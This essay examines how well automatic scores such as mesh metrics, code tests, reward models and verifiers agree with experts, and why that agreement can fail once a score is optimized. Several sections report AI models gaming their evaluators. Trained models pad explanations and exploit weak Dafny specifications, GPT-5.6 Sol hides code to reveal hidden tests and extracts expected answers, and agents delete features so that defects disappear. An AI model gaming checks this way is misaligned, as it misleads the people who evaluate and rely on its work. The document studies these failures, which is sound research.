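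Their table of errors also shows how the model would perform as a gate. It misclassified an average of 1.4 percent of the meshes in the seven defective classes as good, and 16.7 percent of the good meshes as defective. In the collection, where seven in eight meshes are defective, about 98 percent of its rejections would be correct. If only 2.75 percent of a company's meshes were defective, that figure would drop to 14 percent. A test set with balanced classes can therefore make a gate look much more precise than it will be in use.

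Neither model was tested on whether following its advice reduces the simulation error. *A neural network approach for unstructured mesh quality evaluation* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) trains a network on how aircraft meshes affect the solver's convergence, which is closer to a simulation outcome. *AMBER* (2025) presents a program that imitates where experts place small elements. Some of its "expert" meshes came from human experts, and others from programs that refine a mesh wherever an error indicator is high. The main test compares the program's meshes with an expert's, but for Poisson's equation a separate test compares the error indicator at different mesh sizes.

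### Code that passes its tests

In open-source software, anyone can propose a change to a project's code by opening a pull request, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it. Tests are the usual automatic check on a pull request, and the maintainers' decision is the expert judgment.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has twice compared test results with expert review. METR's *Research Update* reported the smaller comparison in August 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large projects, and 38 percent of its attempts passed the tests. METR staff reviewed 15 attempts by hand, including four that had passed, and found none ready to merge. All four passing attempts lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar problems, and one had a fault in its main function that the tests had missed. The reviewers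 estimated that repairing a passing attempt would take 26 minutes on average, while the original tasks had taken human developers 1.3 hours.

These numbers are small, and the reviewers were not the projects' maintainers. They also didn't review human-written changes in the same way, and many of those need revision before merging too.

METR's larger study, from March 2026, dealt with most of these problems. It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from 12 open-source projects, whose grader runs tests on each proposed fix. Four active maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 changes by five AI models, without being told who or what had written them. After adjustment for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions, the merge rate was 24.2 percentage points below the test pass rate, with a standard error of 2.7.

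Maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting changes. Some changes worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions, some broke other code, and some passed the tests but had bugs or did not fix the issue. The tests therefore missed functional failures as well as the style problems they were not designed to check.

GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 passed the tests about equally often, but maintainers found GPT-5's code quality substantially worse. The gap between test results and maintainers' judgments was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had only one maintainer each in the study, so differences between the projects can't be separated from differences in how strict the maintainers were.

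The tests rarely rejected fixes that maintainers would have accepted. METR showed maintainers failed fixes for 27 issues, and they would have accepted a fix for only one of those issues. But this low rate is specific to SWE-bench Verified, whose creators had screened out unfair tests. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the tasks in another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, are broken. Some of its tests reject correct solutions because they require details that the task description never mentions, and others check so little that incomplete solutions pass.

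Even this audit's results depended on who reviewed the tasks. Five engineers examined each suspicious task and classed 34.1 percent of the benchmark as broken, compared with 27.4 percent in an AI-assisted review. The most common problem the engineers found was weak tests, which affected 9.4 percent of tasks, more than twice the share in the AI-assisted review.

METR's study has limits that probably make AI models look worse than they would in practice. The models had only one attempt, while human developers can revise their work after a review. Better instructions might also fix many of the style problems. However, METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which favoured the models. The maintainers also worked without the automated checks they normally have.

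The models date from mid-2024 to September 2025, and several newer generations have appeared since. METR found weak evidence that test scores were improving faster than merge rates, by 9.6 points a year, as might happen if developers train models on test results. When the analysis included only models that were the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, so the study can't establish whether the gap was growing.

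### The noise ceiling

To measure how consistent the maintainers' decisions were, METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68 percent of them.

All of those changes pass the tests, so on this set the tests and the maintainers agree 68 percent of the time. A program that perfectly reproduced the projects' original decisions would do no better. This is an example of a noise ceiling, the highest agreement a proxy can reach with experts, given how much experts disagree with each other or with their own earlier verdicts. Someone who expected 100 percent agreement would mistake disagreement among the experts for errors by the program.

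The 32 percent rejection rate may reflect random inconsistency, but it may also be that a different maintainer made the original decision or that the project's standards changed. Many of the rejections seem to have been close calls, since the maintainers rated about 85 percent of the human changes as at least 80 percent of the way to being mergeable.

METR adjusted for the ceiling by dividing each merge rate by 0.68, which reduced the average gap between test pass rates and merge rates from 34.9 to 24.2 points. These figures imply that about 58 percent of the AI attempts passed the tests and 23 percent would have been merged, or 33 percent after the adjustment.

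The adjustment adds uncertainty that METR's error bars don't include. With only 47 changes, the true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55 to 81 percent, so the gap, estimated at 24.2 points, could be roughly 16 to 30 points.

Dividing by 0.68 also assumes that maintainers never accept a bad change. Let q be the share of test-passing AI changes that deserve merging, and suppose maintainers accept 68 percent of those and a share f of the rest. The merge rate m among test-passing changes is then

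m = 0.68q + f(1 − q), so q = (m − f) / (0.68 − f)

METR's averages imply that maintainers accepted about 39.5 percent of the changes that passed the tests. The share that deserved merging is higher because maintainers also reject some good changes. It is 58 percent if they never accept a bad change and 51 percent if they accept one bad change in ten. METR could have estimated how often maintainers accept bad changes by including some human-written changes with known faults.

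When experts give ratings instead of yes-or-no verdicts, the ceiling follows from the correlation between them. Suppose each rating is the true quality plus an error, and that the experts' errors are independent and equally large. If two experts' ratings correlate at ρ, the true quality correlates with either expert's ratings at

√ρ

If two experts' scores correlate at ρ = 0.5, even a perfect proxy would reach a correlation of only 0.71 with one expert's scores. Averaging the two experts' scores cancels some of their errors and raises the maximum to √(2ρ/(1 + ρ)), or 0.82 here.

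*SimuVerity* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that build models in the engineering program Simulink, compares its automatic evaluator with two experts. The experts rated 30 of the agents' models on a five-point scale without seeing the automatic scores. Their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.87 with each other, so the highest correlation an automatic score could be expected to reach is about 0.93 with one expert and 0.96 with the average of both. (These limits are approximate because the formulas are for Pearson's coefficient.) The evaluator came close to them, reaching 0.88 with one expert, 0.94 with the other and 0.94 with their average.

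The evaluator agreed with the second expert more closely than the first expert did. This does not necessarily make it a better judge than either expert, because a comparison between two experts contains both experts' errors. The correlation between experts is therefore not an upper limit on a proxy's correlation with an expert, and a proxy that matches it may still have room to improve.

SimuVerity's figures are high partly because the models varied widely in quality, and 12 of the 30 had an automatic score of zero. Without those 12, the correlation with the experts' average was 0.88, with a 95 percent interval from 0.72 to 0.94. As with mesh metrics, the figure for the better products matters more when the score is used as a target.

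Replacing the experts with AI reviewers makes it easier to collect more verdicts, but doesn't guarantee a better criterion. In *MechFoundry* (2026), AI agents carried out engineering simulations, and two panels of three AI reviewers graded them with the same rubric. Each panel used a different model. The kappa between the panels' majority votes was 0.25 for geometry, 0.23 for boundary conditions and 0.19 for materials. No human engineer graded the simulations, so it isn't clear which panel was closer to an expert's opinion, but the panels agreed too little for both to have been very close to it.

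### Complexity metrics and maintenance

Some programs measure parts of the code quality that METR's maintainers often complained about and that tests don't measure. Complexity metrics measure, for example, how many branches a piece of code has and how deeply its conditions and loops are nested. The usual reason for keeping these numbers low is that developers find deeply nested code harder to understand, which should make it harder to maintain.

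*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) measured nesting and branching in code changes by five AI coding agents and by humans, and followed merged changes for 90 days. Claude Code's changes were the most complex, with the most branches per line and a median nesting depth of 4, compared with 3 for every other group. Projects later reverted 10.5 percent of its merged changes, statistically indistinguishable from the 11.5 percent for human changes. Among the groups with a median depth of 3, the revert rate ranged from 6.1 percent for OpenAI Codex to 14.5 percent for Devin.

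Nesting depth doesn't explain the differences between these agents, but this is weak evidence about the metric. People gave the agents different tasks, and a comparison of six groups can hide a relationship that exists among individual changes. To find one, a researcher would have to compare simple and complex changes by the same agent in the same project.

Claude Code also had the lowest rate of later commits per changed line, with a median of 0.5 per hundred lines against 5.3 for humans. Dividing by length accounts for nearly all of this tenfold difference, because Claude Code's median change was 495 lines long, compared with 52 for humans. Kraishan found only a negligible difference in the number of later commits without that division, so the lower rate doesn't show that Claude Code's complex code was unusually easy to maintain.

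Reverts and later commits are also indirect measures of understanding. A developer may avoid changing code because it is confusing. A more direct experiment would measure how quickly and accurately developers explain or modify code with different complexity scores.

### When experts are wrong about the outcome

The noise ceiling assumes that experts make independent errors. If they share a mistaken belief, they agree with each other more, and a proxy can match them closely by reproducing the mistake.

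Engineers have put a great deal of manual work into meshes made of hexahedra, which are much harder to generate than tetrahedra, because many of them expect more accurate results. Schneider, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *A Large Scale Comparison of Tetrahedral and Hexahedral Elements*, tested this expectation on elliptic equations. One of their simpler tests bends a square beam, using about 740 nodes for the tetrahedra and 750 for the hexahedra:

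| Element | Error per unit of force | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear tetrahedron | 0.0061 | 0.06 |
| Linear hexahedron | 0.0013 | 0.08 |
| Quadratic tetrahedron | 0.00009 | 0.70 |
| Quadratic hexahedron | 0.00005 | 1.09 |

The engineers' preference for hexahedra is justified with linear elements, where hexahedra have about a fifth of the error of tetrahedra and take slightly more time. But quadratic tetrahedra are far more accurate than linear hexahedra. When Schneider and colleagues refined the hexahedral meshes to reach the same error, the quadratic tetrahedra were about four times faster. Earlier studies had given mixed results, partly because they compared elements of different degrees on different problems.

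Schneider and colleagues used manufactured solutions to compare hexahedral and tetrahedral meshes on 3,200 models from a public collection and 237 from published work on hexahedral meshing. For each hexahedral mesh, they made a tetrahedral one with nearly the same number of nodes. On the 237 models, the two types gave comparable accuracy. On the larger set, quadratic tetrahedra were about as accurate as the best hexahedra and took less time. The program that made the hexahedral meshes left at least one inverted element in 18 percent of them.

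The paper's abstract slightly overstates the results by saying that quadratic tetrahedra outperformed hexahedra in every setting. On a finer mesh of the square beam, quadratic hexahedra took 11 seconds to reach about the same error that quadratic tetrahedra reached in 17. A square beam suits hexahedra unusually well, since a regular grid fits it exactly. The study also left out shocks, fracture and other problems where hexahedra may have advantages. It still undermines a general preference for hexahedra in problems such as heat conduction and elasticity.

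Appearance can mislead an expert. In one test, Schneider and colleagues simulated squeezing a square of nearly incompressible material, which linear elements handle badly. Triangular elements gave a visibly unstable result, while quadrilateral elements gave one that was symmetric, "goodlooking" and wrong. A reviewer would probably have rejected the triangular result and accepted the quadrilateral one.

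Software maintainers can be wrong about outcomes too. In *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) studied changes by AI agents that were meant to make programs faster. They took 30 changes that maintainers had merged and measured the program's speed repeatedly before and after each one, at three workload sizes. Eighteen delivered the claimed improvement, three delivered less than claimed, six showed no gain of at least 5 percent, and three made the program slower.

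The tests that came with the changes would not have revealed this. In 17 of the 28 cases where the tests could run on the old code, they also passed on it, so they couldn't distinguish the new version from the old one. One test allowed 100 milliseconds for a calculation that the old code completed in 41 microseconds, so it would still have passed if the calculation had become 2,000 times slower.

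Fourteen of the 30 changes also altered the program's behaviour in ways their descriptions didn't mention. In ten of these, the new version failed or gave a different result on inputs it was meant to handle. For example, a rate limiter, which blocks clients that send too many requests, let a blocked client back in once more than 1,024 clients were active.

Qi and colleagues chose changes that were easy to run in isolation, which tend to be small optimizations whose benefit is easily lost. The failure rate of nine in 30 may therefore be higher than the rate among all merged performance changes. The result is also weak evidence of how well maintainers can judge speed when they try, because reviewers asked for a measurement in only 3 percent of the 1,262 changes in the wider study.

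Maintainers' decisions depended heavily on the project's history with AI agents. The acceptance rate rose from 33 percent in projects that had merged few of their earlier agent changes to 84 percent in those that had merged most of them. In one project, the agent Devin proposed deleting two lines that duplicated some results. Nobody approved the change, and Devin closed it after eight days. Four weeks later a human developer proposed deleting the same two lines, and another contributor approved the deletion within seven minutes. A program that predicted merges as accurately as possible would have to use the submitter's identity, which has nothing to do with whether the code works.

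Measured outcomes can miss things that experts notice. In *LLM Agents as Suppliers of Physical System Models* (2026), AI agents built simulation models of a real device from measurements. One model matched every measurement but created energy from nothing, a fault exposed by a simple check of the power going in and out. Two other models, both of a magnet, behaved alike, so comparing their outputs did not distinguish them. An expert who read them judged that one could be adapted to a new design, while the other would need to be fitted to the data again.

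## Why agreement can fail once a score is optimized

A program that matches expert reviewers closely is tempting to use as a target. If better work gets higher scores, it seems natural to generate many candidates and keep the one that scores highest, or to train a model until its scores go up. The reasoning is roughly this:

1. On a sample of outputs, higher scores went with higher expert ratings.
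2. The same holds among the best outputs, not only across the whole range.
3. It also holds for outputs unlike those in the sample.
4. Whoever or whatever produces the outputs does not seek out the score's errors.
5. So raising the score raises quality.

Comparing a program with expert reviewers usually tests only the first statement. The next three are assumptions, and any of them can fail while the measured agreement stays high.

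These failures are usually called Goodhart's law. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse when policymakers use them for control. The popular wording is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) credits Keith Hoskin with reformulating Goodhart's remark and Marilyn Strathern with popularising it. The slogan doesn't explain why a measure fails or how badly. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms, most of which match an assumption in the list above.

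| Variant | What goes wrong | Assumption that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting for a high score also selects for lucky errors in the score | Agreement is as good among the best outputs |
| Extremal | Selection reaches outputs where score and quality are related differently | Agreement extends to unfamiliar outputs |
| Adversarial | An agent with other goals exploits the score | The producer does not seek out errors |
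| Causal | Someone raises the score by a route that does not affect quality | Changing the score changes quality |

In the causal variant, a change to an output, or to the process that makes it, raises the score without improving quality. Agreement with experts doesn't rule this out, because the experts compared outputs that already existed. In Manheim and Garrabrant's example, a teacher who alters the marks on a test raises the scores without teaching the students anything.

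### Agreement among the best outputs

Suppose the quality V of an output follows a standard normal distribution, so the average output has a quality of 0. The score is V plus independent, normally distributed noise, with just enough noise to give score and quality a correlation of 0.7. We generate n outputs and keep the one with the highest score. Its expected quality is

0.7 × mₙ

where mₙ is the expected value of the largest of n standard normal numbers. For n = 1,000, mₙ is 3.24, so the expected quality is about 2.3, which is better than roughly 99 percent of outputs.

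Optimization helps here, but the score overstates how much. The winner's expected score is 4.6, about twice its expected quality, because the highest-scoring output usually has both high quality and a positive measurement error. This is the regressional variant, which Manheim and Garrabrant consider unavoidable with any inexact measure. It is also the easiest to correct for. *Embedded Agency* (2019) recommends Bayes' rule, which in this example means multiplying the score by 0.49, the share of its variance that comes from quality.

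By the range restriction formula used earlier for meshes, the correlation falls from 0.7 to about 0.29 among the top 1 percent of outputs by score. A higher score still means higher expected quality at every level, and the argument only requires that some agreement remain at the top.

Optimizing a score can produce outputs that all have the same score but differ in quality. Every code change that passes all its tests has the same test score, yet METR's maintainers accepted only about 40 percent of such changes. Making more attempts to pass the tests cannot help anyone choose between changes that already pass.

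### Outputs unlike the sample

In a modified version of the example, one output in 1,000 is an exploit, which scores 10 but has a quality of −5. The other 999 behave as before.

| Candidates | Chance that the winner is an exploit | Expected quality without exploits | Expected quality with exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.08 | 1.02 |
| 40 | 4% | 1.51 | 1.26 |
| 100 | 10% | 1.76 | 1.11 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 2.27 | −2.33 |
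| 10,000 | Nearly 100% | 2.70 | −5.00 |

When some outputs exploit the score, the expected quality of the highest-scoring candidate peaks at around 40 candidates. Beyond about 350, picking the highest-scoring candidate is worse than picking one at random. Yet the correlation between score and quality over all outputs is still about 0.64, which in most studies would look much the same as 0.7.

An expert audit of a random sample would probably miss the problem. A sample of 300 outputs has a 74 percent chance (0.999³⁰⁰) of including no exploit, in which case the experts would find a correlation of about 0.7. One exploit would lower the correlation to about 0.52, so a single output can determine whether the audit looks reassuring or alarming. The experts would have to review about 3,000 outputs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one exploit.

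The same score works well as a pass/fail threshold. Accepting every output that scores above 0 gives an average quality of 0.56 without exploits and 0.55 with them, because only one in 500 accepted outputs is an exploit. But if we use only the highest-scoring output out of 1,000, there is a 63 percent chance that it is an exploit.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the outcome depends on how often the measure differs from the true goal by a very large amount (the tail of the discrepancy). They distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, where over-optimizing is useless for the goal, from a strong one, where it does harm. The example shows the strong version when exploits have a quality of −5, because heavy optimization is then harmful. If their quality were 0, it would show the weak version, because picking from ever more candidates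 would bring the expected quality back to 0, the same as making no selection. With normally distributed noise and no exploits, neither version applies, and optimization keeps helping, but more and more slowly. The popular wording of Goodhart's law is therefore too strong as a general claim.

A correlation coefficient mostly reflects typical outputs, so it is weak evidence about the extreme scores that optimization produces. Two scores can both correlate with quality at about 0.65, yet optimizing one may improve quality while optimizing the other reduces it.

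### How far a learned score can be pushed

The first careful measurements of this rise and fall came from language models. A reward model learns from people's choices between pairs of outputs to predict which outputs they would prefer. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied what happens to real quality when developers optimize against such a model. Collecting enough human ratings was too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller proxy models on its choices for 90,000 pairs, optimized a language model against each proxy, and scored the results with the gold model.

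They measured optimization pressure by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, which is 0 for the original language model and grows as its outputs become less like the original's. For picking the best of n it is

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

or 5.9 for 1,000 candidates and 10.0 for 60,000. Writing d for the square root of KL, they found that the gold score followed

d(α − βd) for picking the best of n, and d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning

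where α and β depend on the proxy. At first α dominates and quality rises. Later β takes over and quality falls. For the best of n, the peak is at d = α/2β. Gao, Schulman and Hilton chose the first formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 candidates, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000, which is much better evidence than a good fit to old data.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton attribute the fall mainly to the extremal variant. For instance, if longer answers are always better in the proxy's training data, the proxy learns to reward length, and optimization then produces answers far longer than any in that data. Noise of the kind in the first version of the worked example can't explain the fall, because with such noise expected quality always rises with the score. Larger proxies had a smaller β and so held up better under optimization. In their reinforcement learning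 runs, a penalty for moving away from the original model did not improve the gold score at a given KL and had much the same effect as stopping early.

They found that more training data also helped but could not describe the effect with a simple formula. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, have since derived one. Their model is close to the worked example without exploits: output qualities are independent normal values with standard deviation σ, and comparisons between pairs are the only information about them. They prove that no method of using the comparisons can gain more than

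σ √( 2 · min{ K, ln(1 + 2pM) } )

where K is the limit on KL, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible outputs that are relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. With few comparisons, extra optimization pressure has nothing left to work with and risks amplifying the proxy's errors.

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons from a gold model with 70 billion parameters and picked the best of up to 8,192 answers. For their smallest proxy, the peak gain closely followed √(ln M), with an R² of 0.992, while growth in proportion to M fitted badly, with an R² of 0.571. The formula ln M fitted almost as well as √(ln M), at 0.990, so for that proxy the experiment shows that returns diminish steeply but doesn't establish the exact curve. Multiplying the comparisons by 500 raises √(ln M) by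 only 40 percent.

Both experiments use a model in place of people, so they miss any gap between the gold model and what people actually want.

### Training against a verifier with known faults

In the worked example, exploits are always one in 1,000 outputs. Training changes that proportion, because it makes high-scoring outputs more likely. If an exploit starts at one in a million and each round of training doubles its odds, it makes up about half of all outputs after 20 rounds. An audit of the untrained model would almost certainly have missed it.

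This failure is usually hard to observe because nobody knows the true quality of each output during training. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built a task where a program can compute that quality. In the task, access rules decide whether an AI agent's request to use a tool goes through. Each request has ten features, such as the tool, the user's role and any past violations, which gives 124,416 possible requests. A language model has to explain a decision by citing the features responsible for it.

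A set of features is a sufficient reason if it guarantees the decision whatever the other features are, and it is minimal if no feature can be dropped. The program lists all the minimal sufficient reasons. Precision P is the share of cited features that belong to at least one of them, and recall R is the largest share of any single one that the explanation covers. Apart from penalties for excessive length and wrong decisions, the true reward is

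2PR / (P + R)

An explanation that cites eight features, including the only three that matter, has a precision of 3/8 and a recall of 1, so its true reward is 0.55. A simpler check, common in research on explanations, tests only whether the cited features are sufficient. These eight are sufficient, so the check gives the explanation the maximum score.

Before training, Arunkumar and colleagues tested the sufficiency check on pairs of prepared explanations. It ranked the better one higher about 79 percent of the time, counting ties as half. They then trained a model with 4 billion parameters for 150 steps against each of seven faulty verifiers, and against the exact verifier for comparison. The model's true reward started at 0.731.

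| Verifier used in training | Fault | Verifier's own score at the end | True reward at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | None | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| Sufficiency | Ignores irrelevant citations | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Recall only | Ignores irrelevant citations | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| Decision only | Ignores the reasons | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Noisy reader | Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Outdated rules | Lacks one rule | 0.62 | 0.88 |
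| Coarse categories | Confuses related features | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| AI judge | Uses a language model to find the citations | 1.00 | 0.87 |

The verifiers' scores come from the last training steps, and the true rewards come from 96 new cases. On those 96 cases, the sufficiency check's score was 0.940, while the true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667. The model had learned to pad its explanations, and the average number of cited features rose from 6.0 to 7.5. In a second run, the average rose from 5.1 to 8.6, and the true reward fell to 0.639.

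A developer who saw only the verifiers' scores could not have told the good runs from the bad ones. The AI judge and the sufficiency check both ended at 1.00, but one of the two models trained on them improved and the other got worse. The outdated rules gave one of the lowest scores to the best model in the table. Their scores did not accurately measure how good each explanation was, but they usually ranked the better of two explanations higher, and this kind of training relies mainly on the ranking.

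The decision-only verifier failed for a different reason. Nearly every explanation gave the right decision, so in 137 of the 150 training steps all attempts got the same score, which left no difference to reinforce.

For the same amount of ranking error reaching training, verifiers that overrated explanations reduced true reward 2.3 times as much as those that underrated them. An overgenerous verifier rewards a particular bad habit, which the model can learn, while an overly harsh one mostly wastes effort. Arunkumar and colleagues fitted this relationship after the runs, so they repeated the experiment with different software and a second model. The direction was the same, but the new ratio was 3.2, with an interval from 1.0 to 10.5. Sufficiency training did worse than exact training in all ten replication runs, by 0.017 to 0.096, compared with 0.218 in the original experiment. None of the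 several explanations they tested in preregistered experiments accounted for the smaller loss.

One replication result suggests that a model's ability affects how much true reward it loses to sufficiency training. The second model lost almost none when it started at 0.672, but it lost 0.087 after longer preparation had raised its starting point to 0.764. A weak model may be unable to find the exploit. No model in the study had more than 4 billion parameters, so the study provides little evidence of how the effect grows beyond that size.

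The damage could also go unnoticed on another test. When the padded model explained decisions under real access policies, it had the highest combined score of all the versions, because citing nearly every feature lowers precision only slightly when most features matter.

### Valid proofs of weak specifications

Even proof checkers may not be safe from this problem, although they don't make the mistakes that judges and rubrics do. The verifier for the programming language Dafny, for example, proves that code meets its specification for every possible input, but the proof guarantees nothing beyond the specification, which someone has to write.

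In an MIT master's thesis, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on programming problems that other researchers had translated into Dafny. Code earned 1 point if it verified, 0.1 if it only compiled, and nothing if it altered the specification or switched off the verifier. On 265 problems outside the training set, the average reward rose from 0.022 to 0.581.

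Tan then read the model's answers to five of those problems. One was about packing cowbells into boxes, but its specification only required the result to be zero or more, so the model returned 0. Another asked for the remaining area of a farm. Its specification contained a function that computed the answer, ab − a − b + 1, and the model called that function. Both programs passed verification with valid proofs.

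An honest solution to the cowbell problem would also have passed, so testing the verifier on honest solutions would have shown perfect agreement. Its fault appears only on programs that nobody trying to solve the problem would write.

Five problems are too few to show how much of the rise came from shortcuts, and Tan concludes only that the reward alone doesn't establish better verification. Tan then had an AI model rate all 2,334 Dafny problems in a larger benchmark for how faithful, leaky and difficult they were, and kept 1,149. A new training run on these problems peaked at a reward of only 0.247 and ended at 0.097. The new problems were also harder and required a different output format, so the lower reward doesn't measure the earlier cheating.

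A third run suggests that better specifications can make the reward useful. It used a larger model, which saw the verifier's error messages and had up to four attempts at each problem. During training, the share of the filtered test problems it solved rose from 5.4 to 31.1 percent. The filter allowed some leakage, so a few of these solutions may still be shortcuts.

### More capable producers

Gao, Schulman and Hilton did not expect the adversarial variant in 2022, because their models were not powerful enough to manipulate a reward model deliberately. They warned that their formulas might break down once models became powerful enough to do so. More recent models actively look for faults in the programs that score them.

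METR (2026) ran into this problem when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human would need. METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested with its standard setup. On one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. On another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer.

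The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon (hours) | 95% interval (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 | 5 to 40 |
| Discard | 71 | 13 to 11,400 |
| Count as success | Over 270 | Not given |

METR usually counts cheating as failure, but it did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that most affect the estimate. Cheating may well be most common on those tasks, since a model that cannot finish a task honestly can succeed only by cheating. A benchmark's hardest tasks also separate the best models, so even a moderate amount of cheating can dominate the comparison.

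These figures include only the cheating that METR detected. METR says the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so GPT-5.6 Sol's rate could differ with other wording. OpenAI had the right to review and approve the post before publication, but METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result.

*Fixed or Deleted?* (Wynter, 2026) compared three AI models of different sizes on a simpler task. Wynter planted defects in 25 proposed code changes and asked coding agents to review each change and fix any problems. Each model worked on every change five times. A simple score would check only whether the defect was gone, but an agent can also remove the defect by deleting the new file that contains it, along with the feature the file was meant to add.

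| Model, working alone | Defect gone | Defect repaired and feature kept |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (small) | 38% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (medium) | 72% | 47% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (large) | 80% | 45% |

The simple score ranks the large model first, although that model repaired no more defects than the medium one. The gap between the two columns grows with model size, from 10 points to 25 and then 35. The agents were not optimizing this score and did not know about it, so these deletions may just reflect a different idea of what counts as a fix.

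A second part of the experiment gave the agents a score to satisfy. When a commercial checker reported broken rules and warned them about deleted files, the large model never removed a feature. With the warning turned off, it removed features in 17 of 125 runs, and the number of runs in which the medium model did so rose from 2 to 29. Wynter's company sells the checker, which is a reason for caution about the overall benefits Wynter reports, but the deletions are visible in the final code.

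Some exploits are easy to block once someone has thought of them, but a capable producer may find others that the verifier's designers did not anticipate.

### Does smoothing a mesh make the solver more accurate?

Mesh smoothing moves a mesh's nodes to raise an element-quality score. It is a good test of whether raising a structural score improves the outcome when no one is deliberately exploiting loopholes in the score.

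The simplest case is a metal rod with ends at positions 0 and 1, divided into two linear elements that meet at a node at 0.7. One-dimensional elements have no shape, so a mesh is regular when its elements have equal lengths. Smoothing therefore moves the node to 0.5.

Suppose the exact temperature along the rod is x⁴, which is nearly flat on the left and steep on the right. For steady heat conduction in one dimension, linear elements give the exact temperature at the nodes, so the only error is between them. With the node at 0.7, the largest error is 0.113. Smoothing nearly doubles this to 0.217 because it moves the node away from the steep part.

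With the same two meshes, smoothing cuts the error in the smallest eigenvalue of the earlier vibrating string problem from 4.4 to 2.1. The same smoothing nearly doubles the error in the other problem.

The off-centre node was a defect in the string, whose lowest vibration is symmetrical, but in the rod it was off-centre for a good reason. Real meshes contain both kinds of irregularity, and a score that depends only on geometry can't distinguish them. Experiments by Gao, Huang and their colleagues on randomly damaged meshes, and by Schneider and colleagues on less optimized ones, suggest that smoothing should help a mesh whose irregularities are accidental. They don't justify smoothing a mesh that someone has adapted to a shock wave.

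Smoothing can also damage a property that the score does not measure. In the online discussion *Finite element computations using tmop meshes*, a user of a finite element library describes solving a problem with a known, smooth solution on two series of meshes. Both series used second-order elements, which can be curved because they have extra nodes along their sides. An optimizer had moved the nodes in one series to improve a shape metric. In that series, the error shrank more slowly as the mesh became finer, and the user suspected a bug.

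Another participant reproduced the slowdown by interpolating a smooth function, without running a solver. The slowdown probably occurred because the optimizer had slightly bent the elements. The metric hardly penalizes this bending, but it makes second-order interpolation less accurate. This is one case on one pair of mesh series, and the participant noted that curved elements can improve accuracy elsewhere, for example along a curved boundary between materials.

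Smoothing can be worthwhile for speed as well as accuracy. Since scores like Q measure conditioning fairly well, raising them can make the equations faster to solve even if the answer is no better. *A cost/benefit analysis of simplicial mesh improvement techniques* compares the time it takes to improve a mesh with the solver time saved.

To improve accuracy, the participant in the discussion of optimized meshes recommended including the equation in the optimization, so that the mesh and the solution influence each other. Tyson did something similar by moving nodes according to the truncation error instead of a shape score.

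## Two cases of optimized structural scores: 3D artists' meshes and chip layouts

Games and films also use meshes, but only for the surfaces of objects, and no solver runs on them. Professional artists judge whether such a mesh is well made. Chip designers also score circuit layouts by their geometry, but they can compute how fast the finished circuit would run. AI developers have optimized structural scores in both fields, so we can compare optimization with a measurable outcome (chips) and without one (meshes).

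### What artists want from a mesh

Professional artists build surfaces mostly from quadrilaterals, or quads, with a few triangles. If we enter a quad through one side, leave through the opposite side, and do the same in each quad that follows, the quads we cross form a strip. A strip can close into a ring or end at a triangle or an open border. The continuous lines of edges in such a layout are edge loops, and edge flow is the artists' term for how these lines follow the shape.

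Edge loops save work later because, as Kwon (2026) explains in *PostMesh*, they make a mesh more predictable to select, subdivide, animate and unwrap. Subdividing splits the faces to get a smoother surface. Unwrapping cuts and flattens the surface so that an artist can paint an image onto it. In animation, edge loops around an elbow let the surface fold evenly when the arm bends.

AI programs that create 3D shapes from text or images usually produce dense meshes of disordered triangles. A second kind of model turns the dense mesh into a compact one like those artists make. Developers first train this model on existing meshes, then often fine-tune it with direct preference optimization, which takes pairs of the model's own outputs and makes the better mesh in each pair more likely relative to the worse one. DeepMesh, an early example, was trained on 5,000 pairs that people had compared. Later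 developers used a program to choose the better mesh.

### Mesh-RFT and the boundary edge ratio

*Mesh-RFT* (2025) replaces the human comparisons, which it describes as expensive and subjective, with three automatic measures. The first is the boundary edge ratio:

BER = edges that belong to only one face / all edges

A closed surface has a ratio of 0. The second measure is the topology score. A program merges neighbouring triangles into quads where it can, and computes

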